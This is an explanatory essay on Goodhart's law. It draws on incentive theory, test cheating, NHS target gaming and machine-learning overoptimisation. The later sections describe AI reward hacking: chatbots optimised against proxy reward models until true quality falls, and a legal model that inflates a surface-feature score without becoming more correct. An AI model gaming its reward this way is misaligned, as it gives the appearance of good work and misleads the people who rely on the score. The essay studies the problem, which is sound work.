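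Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a gentler version. A salesperson sells goods, which the firm can count perfectly, and builds the firm's reputation, which it can hardly measure, partly because unhappy customers complain more often than happy ones send thanks. If the two tasks compete for time, the firm should pay less for each sale than the sale is worth. When it pays the full value, the salesperson keeps selling until the last sale is barely worth the effort, so a small cut in the commission costs the firm almost nothing and frees time for building reputation. An employer can therefore encourage hard-to-measure work either by paying for a poor measure of it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. If every hour spent on one task is taken from the other and the employer has no measure of quality, the best bonus for quantity is zero.

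All this assumes that people do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. If they did no work without one, an employer would get nothing in return for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that workers enjoy working up to a point, which seems reasonable for most teachers.

The theory fits some patterns in real contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for remodelling a home rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. They also mention a rival explanation, which is that homeowners change the design more often, and this would make a deadline hard to enforce.

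Fast-food chains offer a neater comparison because they run some restaurants themselves and franchise others that are almost identical. A franchisee keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. Rewarding franchisees strongly for sales is less dangerous because they also bear the long-term loss if they neglect the kitchen or the restaurant's reputation.

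Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and another employee the rest, with weaker bonuses. They admit that this is often impossible. For example, a factory cannot assign the speed and the care needed to assemble a clock to different workers.

### Four attributes and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a measure that covers only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. A constraint acts as a shared budget that every increase in an attribute draws on, so once the budget is spent, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine raises the measure step by step, as far as the constraint allows. The model leaves out wages and risk.

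They prove that if this process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose it settled with one of them still above the floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the budget without affecting the measure, and spending it on a measured attribute would raise the measure. So the measure was not yet at its maximum, and the process could not have settled there. The result can be lopsided because the proof doesn't depend on how much the person values an omitted attribute, so a priceless one falls to its floor just as a trivial one does.

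Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a program that recommends content to users. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include two attributes in the measure, but the mechanism is easier to see with revenue alone.

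Suppose the program's four attributes start at 2, 3, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero. Their squares add up to 85, which leaves some slack. The table assumes that once the slack is gone, the three omitted attributes shrink in proportion so that revenue can keep rising.

| Stage | Revenue (M) | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
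| Slack used up | 4.4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 19.4 |
| | 6 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 19.3 |
| | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| | 9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 16.3 |
| Maximum revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At first the measure is a good guide. Raising revenue takes nothing from the other attributes, and the total rises from 17 to more than 19. The best possible total is 20, with all four attributes at 5. As revenue keeps rising, the total levels off and then falls. Once revenue passes about 8.7, the total is lower than it was at the start, as the strong form of the law predicts.

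Most of the damage comes as revenue nears its maximum. Raising it from 9.9 to 10, a gain of about 1%, eliminates the last 2.4 points of everything else. A company that stopped at 8 would have most of the revenue and a total of 18. At the maximum, the measure and the goal are both 10, with no discrepancy between them, because revenue is the only thing left.

Someone who watched only the revenue would miss the turning point, because revenue rises throughout. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI are in this position. They think that developers cannot write down everything people want, and that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation will begin to do harm. They conclude that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The example supports their claim about the turning point, because calculating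 it requires knowing about the attributes that the measure omits. But the severity of the failure also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall and on whether the measured ones depend on them.

### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender example, the total cannot fall below 10 at maximum revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger theorem, in which the loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold.

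The first condition is that no attribute can keep changing forever without making the world either impossible or bad. More exactly, for any level of the goal, the possible states that reach that level must all lie within finite limits. This holds, for example, if values and costs add up across attributes, each extra unit of budget spent on an attribute brings less and less benefit, eventually almost none, and every unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of budget. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any outcome, however bad, some floor is low enough to guarantee that full optimisation will end up there or somewhere worse.

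An invented company shows how this works. Its managers maximise dividends, and every extra £1 million of dividends takes £1 million from the company's reserves, which can fall below zero if it borrows. Let d and r be the changes in dividends and reserves, in millions of pounds, and let the goal be

G = 2 − 2^(−d) − 2^(−r)

Each further £1 million of dividends or reserves adds half as much to the goal as the one before, and each further £1 million lost lowers it by twice as much as the one before. The goal is 0 at today's levels. Moving £1 million from reserves to dividends lowers it to −0.5, moving £5 million lowers it to about −30, and moving £10 million lowers it to about −1,022. If lenders refuse credit after £3 million has been moved, the goal stops falling at about −6, but if they never refuse, it keeps falling as more is moved.

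The recommender cannot do this because cutting an attribute that is already close to zero frees almost none of its budget, and below zero the attribute's square would start to grow again, using more of the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case that meets the theorem's conditions. Its total does fall below where it started, so it illustrates the mechanism, but it does not show a loss without limit. The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises completely and that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the measure along the way.

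### Helpful attributes, slack and tolerable neglect

The models assume that the attributes compete, that no slack is left for improving one without taking from another, and that neglecting an attribute is intolerable. How far the results apply outside the models depends on how well these assumptions hold.

Improving one attribute often makes it easier to improve another. In the teacher's case, practising reading may make it easier to teach children to argue from a text. If an extra hour of tested teaching adds a quarter of an hour of the untested kind, the displacement is negative. With both kinds worth 10 an hour, the extra hour is worth 12.5 to the pupils, and the ministry should pay a larger bonus than if the tasks were unrelated. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the effect reverses only if one kind of teaching makes the other easier to do, and it isn't enough that children benefit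 more from having both.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out the possibility that an omitted attribute raises the measured one, because every attribute always uses up some of the budget. Allowing for this softens their conclusion. Suppose contented users return more often, so that each point of well-being adds half a point of revenue without using any more attention. Revenue then starts at 5 instead of 2, which brings the starting total to 20. At maximum revenue, well-being is 4.5 instead of zero, but that is still below its starting level of 6. Quality and diversity still fall to zero, and the total drops to 15.7. Maximising a measure preserves an omitted attribute only to the extent that it raises the measure, and people usually want more of it than that.

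Slack postpones the harm because people can use spare time or budget to raise the measured attribute without reducing the others, as in the first step of the table. An experiment in Chinese factories suggests how quickly a strong reward can use up that slack. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices in five firms. The managers counted each worker's output but checked few items for quality and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item in secret. Each worker spent one period with a bonus for output above a target, worth about 40% of base pay on average, and another with only a letter of encouragement.

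Output was 16% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. The average defect rate was 0.9% before the experiment, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. The bonus rate was a third higher than the letter rate, but after adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues put the increase at 72%. Their calculation used logarithms, and because about a quarter of the observations had no defects and zero has no logarithm, they added a tiny number to every observation. They report that their results hold up when that number changes, but the direction of the effect is still more certain than its size because the adjusted and unadjusted increases differ so much.

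The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the starting level, with no significant change in the adjusted defect rate. So the workers could produce somewhat more without making more mistakes, but the bonus pushed them past that point. Nearly all of the bonus's effect came from workers on a fixed hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and defect rate by 97% compared with the letter alone. Workers already paid per item increased their output by only 4%, and their defect rate did not change significantly. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the published version, reports the same contrast. The workers paid per item may already have been close to their limit before the bonus. If so, introducing the first reward for quantity may matter more than increasing an existing one.

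A loss of quality may not matter much if neglect still leaves quality at a tolerable level, as it probably did in the factories. If each item offers one chance to make a mistake, workers with the letter make 988 sound items and 12 faulty ones. In the same time, workers with the bonus make 1,143 sound items and about 19 faulty ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm gains unless a faulty item costs more than twenty times what a sound one earns. In the recommender example, raising the minimum for the omitted attributes from zero to 3 raises the total at maximum pressure from 10 to 17.5, which is below the peak but slightly above the total with no pressure.

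The harm can be much worse when the measure leaves out safety. Until 2007, some bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a sum for each passenger while others received a fixed wage. Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2015), in *The War for the Fare*, compared the two systems on similar routes. Where drivers were paid per passenger, people waited 13% less time for a bus, but there were 67% more accidents per kilometre. Nobody assigned the pay systems at random, so other differences between the operators may explain part of the gap. Holmström suspects that a similar trade-off contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which had many possible causes. The company encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easier to measure than strict attention to safety rules. A short delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry almost no risk, but it leaves no backup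 if the main system fails before the repair.

Many other studies have found little or no loss in unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which teacher bonuses improved the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones that the researchers measured. They also cite a company that paid workers for each car windscreen they installed but made them replace faulty ones at their own expense. They suspect that many of these studies found little loss because the employer could see the unrewarded work, and the workers knew it. Work that earns no bonus can still affect a worker's prospects if the boss is likely to notice it.

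## When the people being measured respond

In the Chinese factories, a bonus for output led people to work faster and less carefully, but they did pack more clocks. People whose pay or job depends on a number can also change the number without producing anything.

Suppose the education ministry repeats its contest among 100 reading schemes, this time with perfectly accurate trials, and announces it a year ahead. The best scheme truly adds 2.5 marks. One publisher, whose scheme is only average, gets hold of an old test paper and builds its lessons around the words in it. Pupils on this scheme score five marks more but read no better, and the ministry adopts the scheme. A repeat trial in another school would expose a lucky result, but this scheme gains the same five marks there because its lessons fit the test wherever children sit it.

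### Changing the measure without changing the goal

The publisher's trick is both a **causal** and an **adversarial** failure. It is causal because the lessons raise the score without improving anyone's reading, and adversarial because the publisher, which has its own aims, looked for a way to do that.

Causal failure can happen without anyone gaming the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine planners who use an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If they build many in one place, the windmills slow the wind and the model's predictions for that place become wrong.

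An intervention can break the link between learning and marks at several points. A teacher can alter the marks directly, or the school can act on a step in between. Children who have learnt more write better homework, which earns higher marks, but if the school hands out model answers to copy, the marks no longer depend on what anyone has learnt. The link can also weaken when someone acts on a shared cause. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, scores on two tests agree partly because some children are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test technique, both scores may rise, but each becomes a poorer guide to the other. The children need not be worse off, though more of this training may achieve little.

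An opponent makes the distortion worse by searching for weak points in the measure. Chance errors in the ministry's trials favour no publisher, but this publisher studied the test to find out where marks were easiest to gain. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, an agent who knows which measure the authority will use makes sure that options with a large discrepancy serve the agent's own ends. When the authority selects on M, it therefore also selects what the agent wants.

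A publisher with a poor scheme has more reason to do this than one with a good scheme, which can win honestly. The gap between the measure and the goal therefore tends to be largest for the worst schemes, and the ministry can end up with a worse scheme than if it had chosen at random. An authority that pays for results instead of choosing between options runs the same risk, as in the fable about the cobras.

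### Three responses to a target

Followers of W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on quality in manufacturing, distinguish three ways of meeting a target. People can improve the work, distort the work or distort the data.

An ambulance service may have to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. It can improve the work by hiring more crews. It can distort the work by moving crews from villages to the city, where each crew will reach more people in time, while villagers wait longer. Or it can distort the data by recording a journey of eight minutes and 40 seconds as seven minutes and 59 seconds. False records hide the service's need for more crews, although they don't slow any ambulance down.

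Whether a change improves or distorts the work depends on the goal. Moving crews to the city might be an improvement if the goal is to save as many lives as possible, because more people live there, but it probably isn't if the goal includes a decent service for everyone.

All three responses can produce the same figure. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in England's National Health Service (NHS), points out that officials who see only that an organisation has met its target cannot tell which response produced the result. Bevan and Hood think the extent of gaming depends on motive and opportunity, and they sort people by motive. "Saints" report their own failures, as one London hospital did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. "Honest triers" neither volunteer nor hide their failures. "Reactive gamers" share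 the official aims but will game a target if they have a reason and a chance. "Rational maniacs" reject the aims and manipulate data to conceal their actions. A target can also change this mix, because honest managers will see that they are at a disadvantage if gamers collect the rewards.

Economists usually explain how people respond to a measure by comparing the effort and risk of each way to raise their score. Suppose a teacher needs ten more marks per pupil and could get them through 40 hours of good teaching, ten hours of drilling the test format, or a few minutes of changing pupils' answers. A teacher who cares only about the score will choose good teaching only if drilling has stopped working and the risk of being fired for changing answers is too high. Conscience makes both shortcuts less appealing, and many teachers would never change answers because of it.

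In 2026, an internal Amazon leaderboard called Kirorank scored employees on how much they used Kiro, the company's AI platform for software developers. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026), some employees climbed the rankings by giving unnecessary tasks to AI agents, programs that can work through a task on their own. This cost the employees almost nothing, but Amazon had to pay for the computing. A senior executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and the company shut the leaderboard down, saying it had been a trial version and never an approved tool.

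In October 2026 Amazon published a memo in which its engineering leaders called measures such as the amount of AI use "deeply flawed". They still considered them appropriate, if used with care, for thinking about engineers' careers and teams' performance, because the measures had correlated well with useful results. That correlation may have held among people who used AI to get their work done, but it is weak evidence about people who use it to climb a leaderboard. The memo partly allows for this by advising managers to check whether the heaviest users are also delivering more.

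### Cheating teachers in Chicago

The most direct way for a school to distort its data is to alter answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for this kind of cheating in Chicago's public schools, using each pupil's answer to each question on a yearly multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that a cheating teacher tends to leave. The first is that scores jump in one year, then fall or barely rise in the next, because the children never learnt the material. The second is an unusual pattern of answers. Many children may give the same run of answers, or a class may get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign alone is weak evidence, since a class can have a lucky year, and a teacher who spent months on fractions may produce an unusual pattern of answers. But the two signs are almost unrelated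 in ordinary classrooms, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many more classrooms showed both than would be expected by chance.

They estimated that serious cheating took place on at least one test in 4 to 5% of classrooms each year, though the true figure is probably higher. When they tested their method by correcting six answers for half the children in a class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases. When they simulated good teachers who raised scores by the same amount without cheating, it wrongly flagged only 2% of them.

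In spring 2002 the school system let the researchers retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. They had chosen the classrooms beforehand, based on what their method suggested about each. The table shows the average gain in reading since the previous year, in the test's own units. The citywide average gain on the original test was 14.3.

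| Classrooms | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| No large gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Both groups with suspicious answers lost more than half their gain, while the teachers Jacob and Levitt had identified as good kept all of theirs. The second row shows that a false score can harm children. Those children had made only about half the usual progress, but their scores showed them keeping up, so nobody had a reason to help them.

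Cheating was more common where it was easier or more useful. It was 65% less likely in classrooms that combined two grades, where a cheating teacher had to deal with two sets of correct answers. It was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. It was also more common where more of the children's scores counted in the official results.

From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to hold back pupils with very low scores. In classrooms well below average, probation raised the likelihood of cheating on a given test by 0.43 of a percentage point and holding pupils back raised it by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classrooms well above average showed no significant change. The discrepancy therefore grew where children were learning least, as it would if it were weak publishers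 who tailored their schemes to the test. But Jacob and Levitt found no serious cheating in the great majority of classrooms.

### Children near the pass mark

A school can also distort its work without altering answer sheets. Suppose the pass mark is 50, an hour of tutoring adds one mark, and the school is judged only on how many children pass. Ten hours of tutoring would raise a child on 42 from a fail to a pass. The same ten hours would teach a child on 20 or 70 just as much but wouldn't change the pass rate.

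In a 2010 study of Chicago, Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. After the city's 1996 reforms, and again after the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that held schools accountable for pass rates, scores rose among children in the middle of the range but not among those at the bottom. Cheating showed a similar pattern. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers most often cheated on behalf of children who had scored somewhat below the national average the year before, whose scores could most easily lift a school above the threshold.

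The children in the middle may really have learnt more, and the ones at the bottom may have done no worse than in earlier years. To find out whether a target has helped children overall, researchers need an outcome that schools have no reason to manipulate.

### Texas pupils ten years later

Texas began rating its high schools by their test results in the early 1990s. The share of pupils who passed the tenth-grade maths exam rose from 57% among those who entered high school in 1994 to 78% among those who entered in 2000. People called this the "Texas miracle", but other research found that when scores rise on a test that carries consequences, they often rise much less, or not at all, on a similar test that doesn't.

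In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed nearly 890,000 Texas pupils into their mid-twenties. (This is the economist David Deming, not the statistician.) To avoid the lowest rating in 1995, a school needed at least 25% of its pupils to pass each exam. The state raised this standard by five percentage points a year until it reached 50% in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and at risk the next with much the same pupils. The researchers compared year groups in the same school that faced different amounts of pressure.

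The results depended on which rating the school was worried about. The table gives the effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam before reaching high school.

| Effect on weaker pupils | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tenth-grade maths | +4.7 points | No clear change |
| Attending a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
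| Earning a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Few of these pupils went to college at all, so the small gains in the middle column represent increases of about a fifth in attendance and nearly a third in degrees. Stronger pupils showed no clear long-run effect from either kind of pressure.

Deming and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing the easiest way for each kind of school to improve its rating. Special education pupils' scores did not count towards the rating, so a school could raise its pass rate by moving weak pupils into that category. A typical school at risk of the lowest rating had 212 pupils in a year group, and 56% had passed eighth-grade maths. Exempting six pupils who would have failed would raise its pass rate only to 58%. A typical school close to a high rating had 114 pupils and a pass rate of 84%, and exempting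 six would raise it to 89%. Schools at risk of the lowest rating therefore needed to teach many pupils better, while those close to a high rating could improve theirs by reclassifying a few.

The records fit this explanation. In schools close to a high rating, weak pupils were 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education, which more than doubled the usual rate of 2%. The long-run losses disappeared when Deming and colleagues took this into account, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that reclassification caused them. Special education pupils could graduate without passing the tenth-grade exam, and high school graduation among weak pupils in these schools may have risen slightly. An official who used graduation rates to check the test scores would therefore have been misled by both measures.

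The study shows that the same exam and ratings helped weak pupils in some schools and harmed them in others. It compares schools under more and less pressure within a single system, so it cannot show whether Texas would have done better with no ratings.

### Ambulances and waiting lists in England

From 2001 the British government published a star rating for each NHS trust in England (a trust runs hospitals, ambulances or other services). The rating was based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most, and managers of trusts that did badly risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also measured performance, but without star ratings or direct sanctions, so they can be roughly compared with England.

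Reported performance in England improved sharply. Ambulance trusts had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some reached only about 40%. This became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reached nearly 70%. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of people on the waiting lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

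Some of this was false. Bevan and Hood cite an official inspection that found evidence of "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts. The number of calls normally falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to under eight. The share of emergency calls that trusts counted as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Auditors found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of these cases involved junior staff following incorrect procedures, but others looked deliberate.

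Other trusts changed how they treated patients to meet the targets. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within the time allowed. In the worst case, a hospital's eye clinic had a target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

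Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody audited the figures systematically. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. But some evidence in their paper suggests that part of the improvement was genuine. Surveys asked emergency patients how long they had waited, and no hospital's rating for the four-hour target depended on the answers. The share who said they had waited less than four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%, so either hospitals overstated their performance or patients misremembered.

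The comparison between countries also suggests that planned care really improved, though England may have differed from its neighbours in other ways. Carol Propper and colleagues later compared England with Scotland more formally and also concluded that the targets had shortened waits. They found no apparent decline in other aspects of patient care, so the failure at the eye clinic, though serious, was probably not typical.

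### The four-hour target and deaths

The best evidence on whether patients benefited concerns the four-hour target in English emergency departments, which hospitals visibly distorted their work to meet. Departments must admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours of arrival. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed this target in any week paid $300 for each late patient, compared with the roughly $140 it earned from treating an average one.

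In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The waiting times have a large spike just before four hours, much like the one in the ambulance records, but false records explain very little of this one. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, so Gruber and colleagues used the digits to calculate that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of visits.

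The target covered every hospital, and no systematic records exist from before it began, so Gruber and colleagues could not compare hospitals with and without it, or waits before and after it. They assumed that the target affected only patients who stayed between three hours and six hours 40 minutes. They fitted a smooth curve to all the other waits and used it to estimate how waits in that range would have been distributed without the target. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average, and by an average of 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but now left before then.

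Doctors saved some of this time in questionable ways, ordering more tests and admitting about 12% more of the affected patients to a ward. The extra patients received little treatment there, so many of these admissions seem to have served mainly to end the recorded wait. Costs over the following 30 days rose by about 5%, but deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) report the same reductions in waits and deaths in the published version.

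The evidence suggests that shorter waits saved those lives rather than the extra admissions, because the target's effect on deaths varied with its effect on waits. Both effects differed between patients with more and less severe conditions, while the effect on admissions did not. Both were about the same whether or not the wards were crowded, while the effect on admissions differed. A separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which HealthExec reported in *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED...*, found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. This also suggests that shorter waits save lives, although patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

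The estimate of lives saved assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients' past health was slightly worse, which would, if anything, make the target look less beneficial than it was. A greater worry is that the clock started only when a patient entered the department. If hospitals were still holding patients in ambulances outside, as some had done a decade earlier, the study would miss any harm to people elsewhere who were waiting for those ambulances. The study also does not measure the policy's whole effect, since it takes as given the extra staff and computer systems that hospitals had acquired because of the target.

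Hospitals responded to the target much as Goodhart's law predicts. They moved many patients through just under the time limit and admitted some needlessly to stop the clock. Even so, abolishing the target would probably have led to more deaths, at least in the short run. The extra costs came to roughly $30,000 for each death avoided in the first 30 days, and most of the reduction in deaths remained a year later. A better-designed target might have saved the same lives without the needless admissions.

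## How hard the measure is pushed

Optimisation pressure can come from larger rewards and penalties, a wider search or a more able optimiser. Most people who cite Goodhart's law would expect the four-hour target to have done more damage if English hospitals had paid $3,000 for each late patient instead of $300. A wider search or a more able optimiser need not have the same effect. A wider search for reading schemes kept helping children as long as chance errors followed a bell curve, and a more able publisher may use its ability to write better lessons.

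### An argument for the strong form

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, made a general case for the strong form of the law in a 2022 essay. The argument runs as follows:

1. The measure resembles the goal, so raising the measure improves the goal at first.
2. The resemblance is limited, and optimisation eventually uses it up. The measure keeps rising but the goal stalls.
3. An efficient optimiser carries on regardless. Its further gains come at the goal's expense, and the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimised anything.

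The evidence comes from overfitting, a problem in machine learning. A developer trains a program on labelled photographs so that it can recognise animals in new ones. Accuracy on the training photographs is the measure, and accuracy on new photographs is the goal. Both improve at first. Then the program starts to memorise quirks of the training set, such as a fence that appears behind several dogs, and its accuracy on new photographs stalls and often falls. Sohl-Dickstein considers this pattern extremely general in machine learning and expects it wherever institutions become more efficient. The essay's examples, which Sohl-Dickstein admits are "possibly facile", include school tests and cash bonuses for every scientific publication.

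The first premise is usually safe, because people rarely choose a measure that has nothing to do with their goal. The second fails in the ministry's simplest contest, where half of every extra mark was real no matter how many schemes the ministry compared. The third needs a reason why raising the measure should harm the goal. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that the optimiser's curse explains why the gap between measure and goal widens, but not why the goal falls. A shared budget does explain the fall, as when homework takes time from sleep. But then the harm depends on what the measure leaves out and how much slack there is, as well as on efficiency. The argument therefore describes a common pattern but doesn't prove that it must occur.

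### Why the middle model does worst

One of Sohl-Dickstein's own illustrations counts against the idea that more capability always means more harm. It shows three models fitted to the same ten points on a graph. The models differ in how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, they have.

| Parameters | At the ten points (M) | Away from the points (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Close but not exact | Smooth |
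| 10 | Exact | Extreme swings |
| 10,000 | Exact | Smooth |

The smallest model has too few parameters to pass through every point, so its best fit is a smooth curve that comes close. With ten parameters and ten points, generally only one curve passes through them all, and it may swing wildly between them. With 10,000 parameters, infinitely many curves pass through all ten points, and the usual fitting methods tend to find a gentle one. The ten-parameter model would make by far the worst predictions at a new point.

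Sohl-Dickstein therefore lists two opposite remedies, making the optimiser weaker or making it much stronger. The second works surprisingly well in machine learning, but Sohl-Dickstein thinks applying it blindly to institutions that pursue the wrong goals would be a terrible idea.

That caution seems right, because the score in this illustration has a maximum. Once a curve passes through all ten points, its score cannot improve, and any spare capacity can go into keeping the curve smooth. A school league table has no such limit. However well a school does, it can still overtake a rival or be overtaken, so an abler head teacher has a reason to keep pushing for better results.

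### Searching harder against a reward model

The clearest measurements of overoptimisation come from chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the quality of a chatbot's answers changes as developers optimise them harder for a high score from a reward model, a program that predicts human judgements. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the goal. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, whose scores served as the measure.

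They pushed the measure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly adjusts the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To put the pressure on a scale, Gao and colleagues calculated how far the answers had moved from the ones the chatbot gave originally. Their distance, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If the true quality R starts at zero, these formulas fitted the results:

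best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

In the first formula, α is how fast quality improves at the start, and β controls how soon the gains turn into losses. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

| Answers compared (n) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
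| 100 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Quality peaks at about 150 answers. The chatbot would do worse than with no selection only if it compared more than 24 million answers to each question. The formulas imply the strong form of the law, because quality eventually falls below zero, but the damage can begin long before that point. Quality returns to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak under the first formula and at about 2.7 times that distance under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000, so its prediction for 24 million deserves little trust.

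They think the downturn is mostly extremal failure. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training examples, the model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more training data each raised the peak and reduced the later losses. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of data can support. In their model, true quality rises roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, more pressure brings no further benefit and risks harm. Extra data raises this ceiling on quality slowly. If every comparison is relevant to every question, going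 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about 40%, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

They tested this by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The best quality they could reach followed the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. They also cite Rafael Rafailov and others, who found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on human preferences without a separate reward model.

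Training a model harder on a measure sometimes neither improves nor worsens results on the real goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a score that rewarded surface features of legal writing, such as citations and jargon. During training, that score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while a separate score for correctness stayed close to zero.

The optimiser also doesn't need to intend anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that just keeping the outputs with high scores can make a rare scoring error common. This is how typing errors came to decide the ministry's largest contests.

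### Why the goal turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how often this downturn happens and why. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids in which a program moves from square to square and collects rewards. For each world they drew a true reward at random, blended it with a second random reward to make a measure, and trained the program on the measure with increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often schools or companies overoptimise. The experiments do show that strong pressure on an imperfect measure does not always cause a fall.

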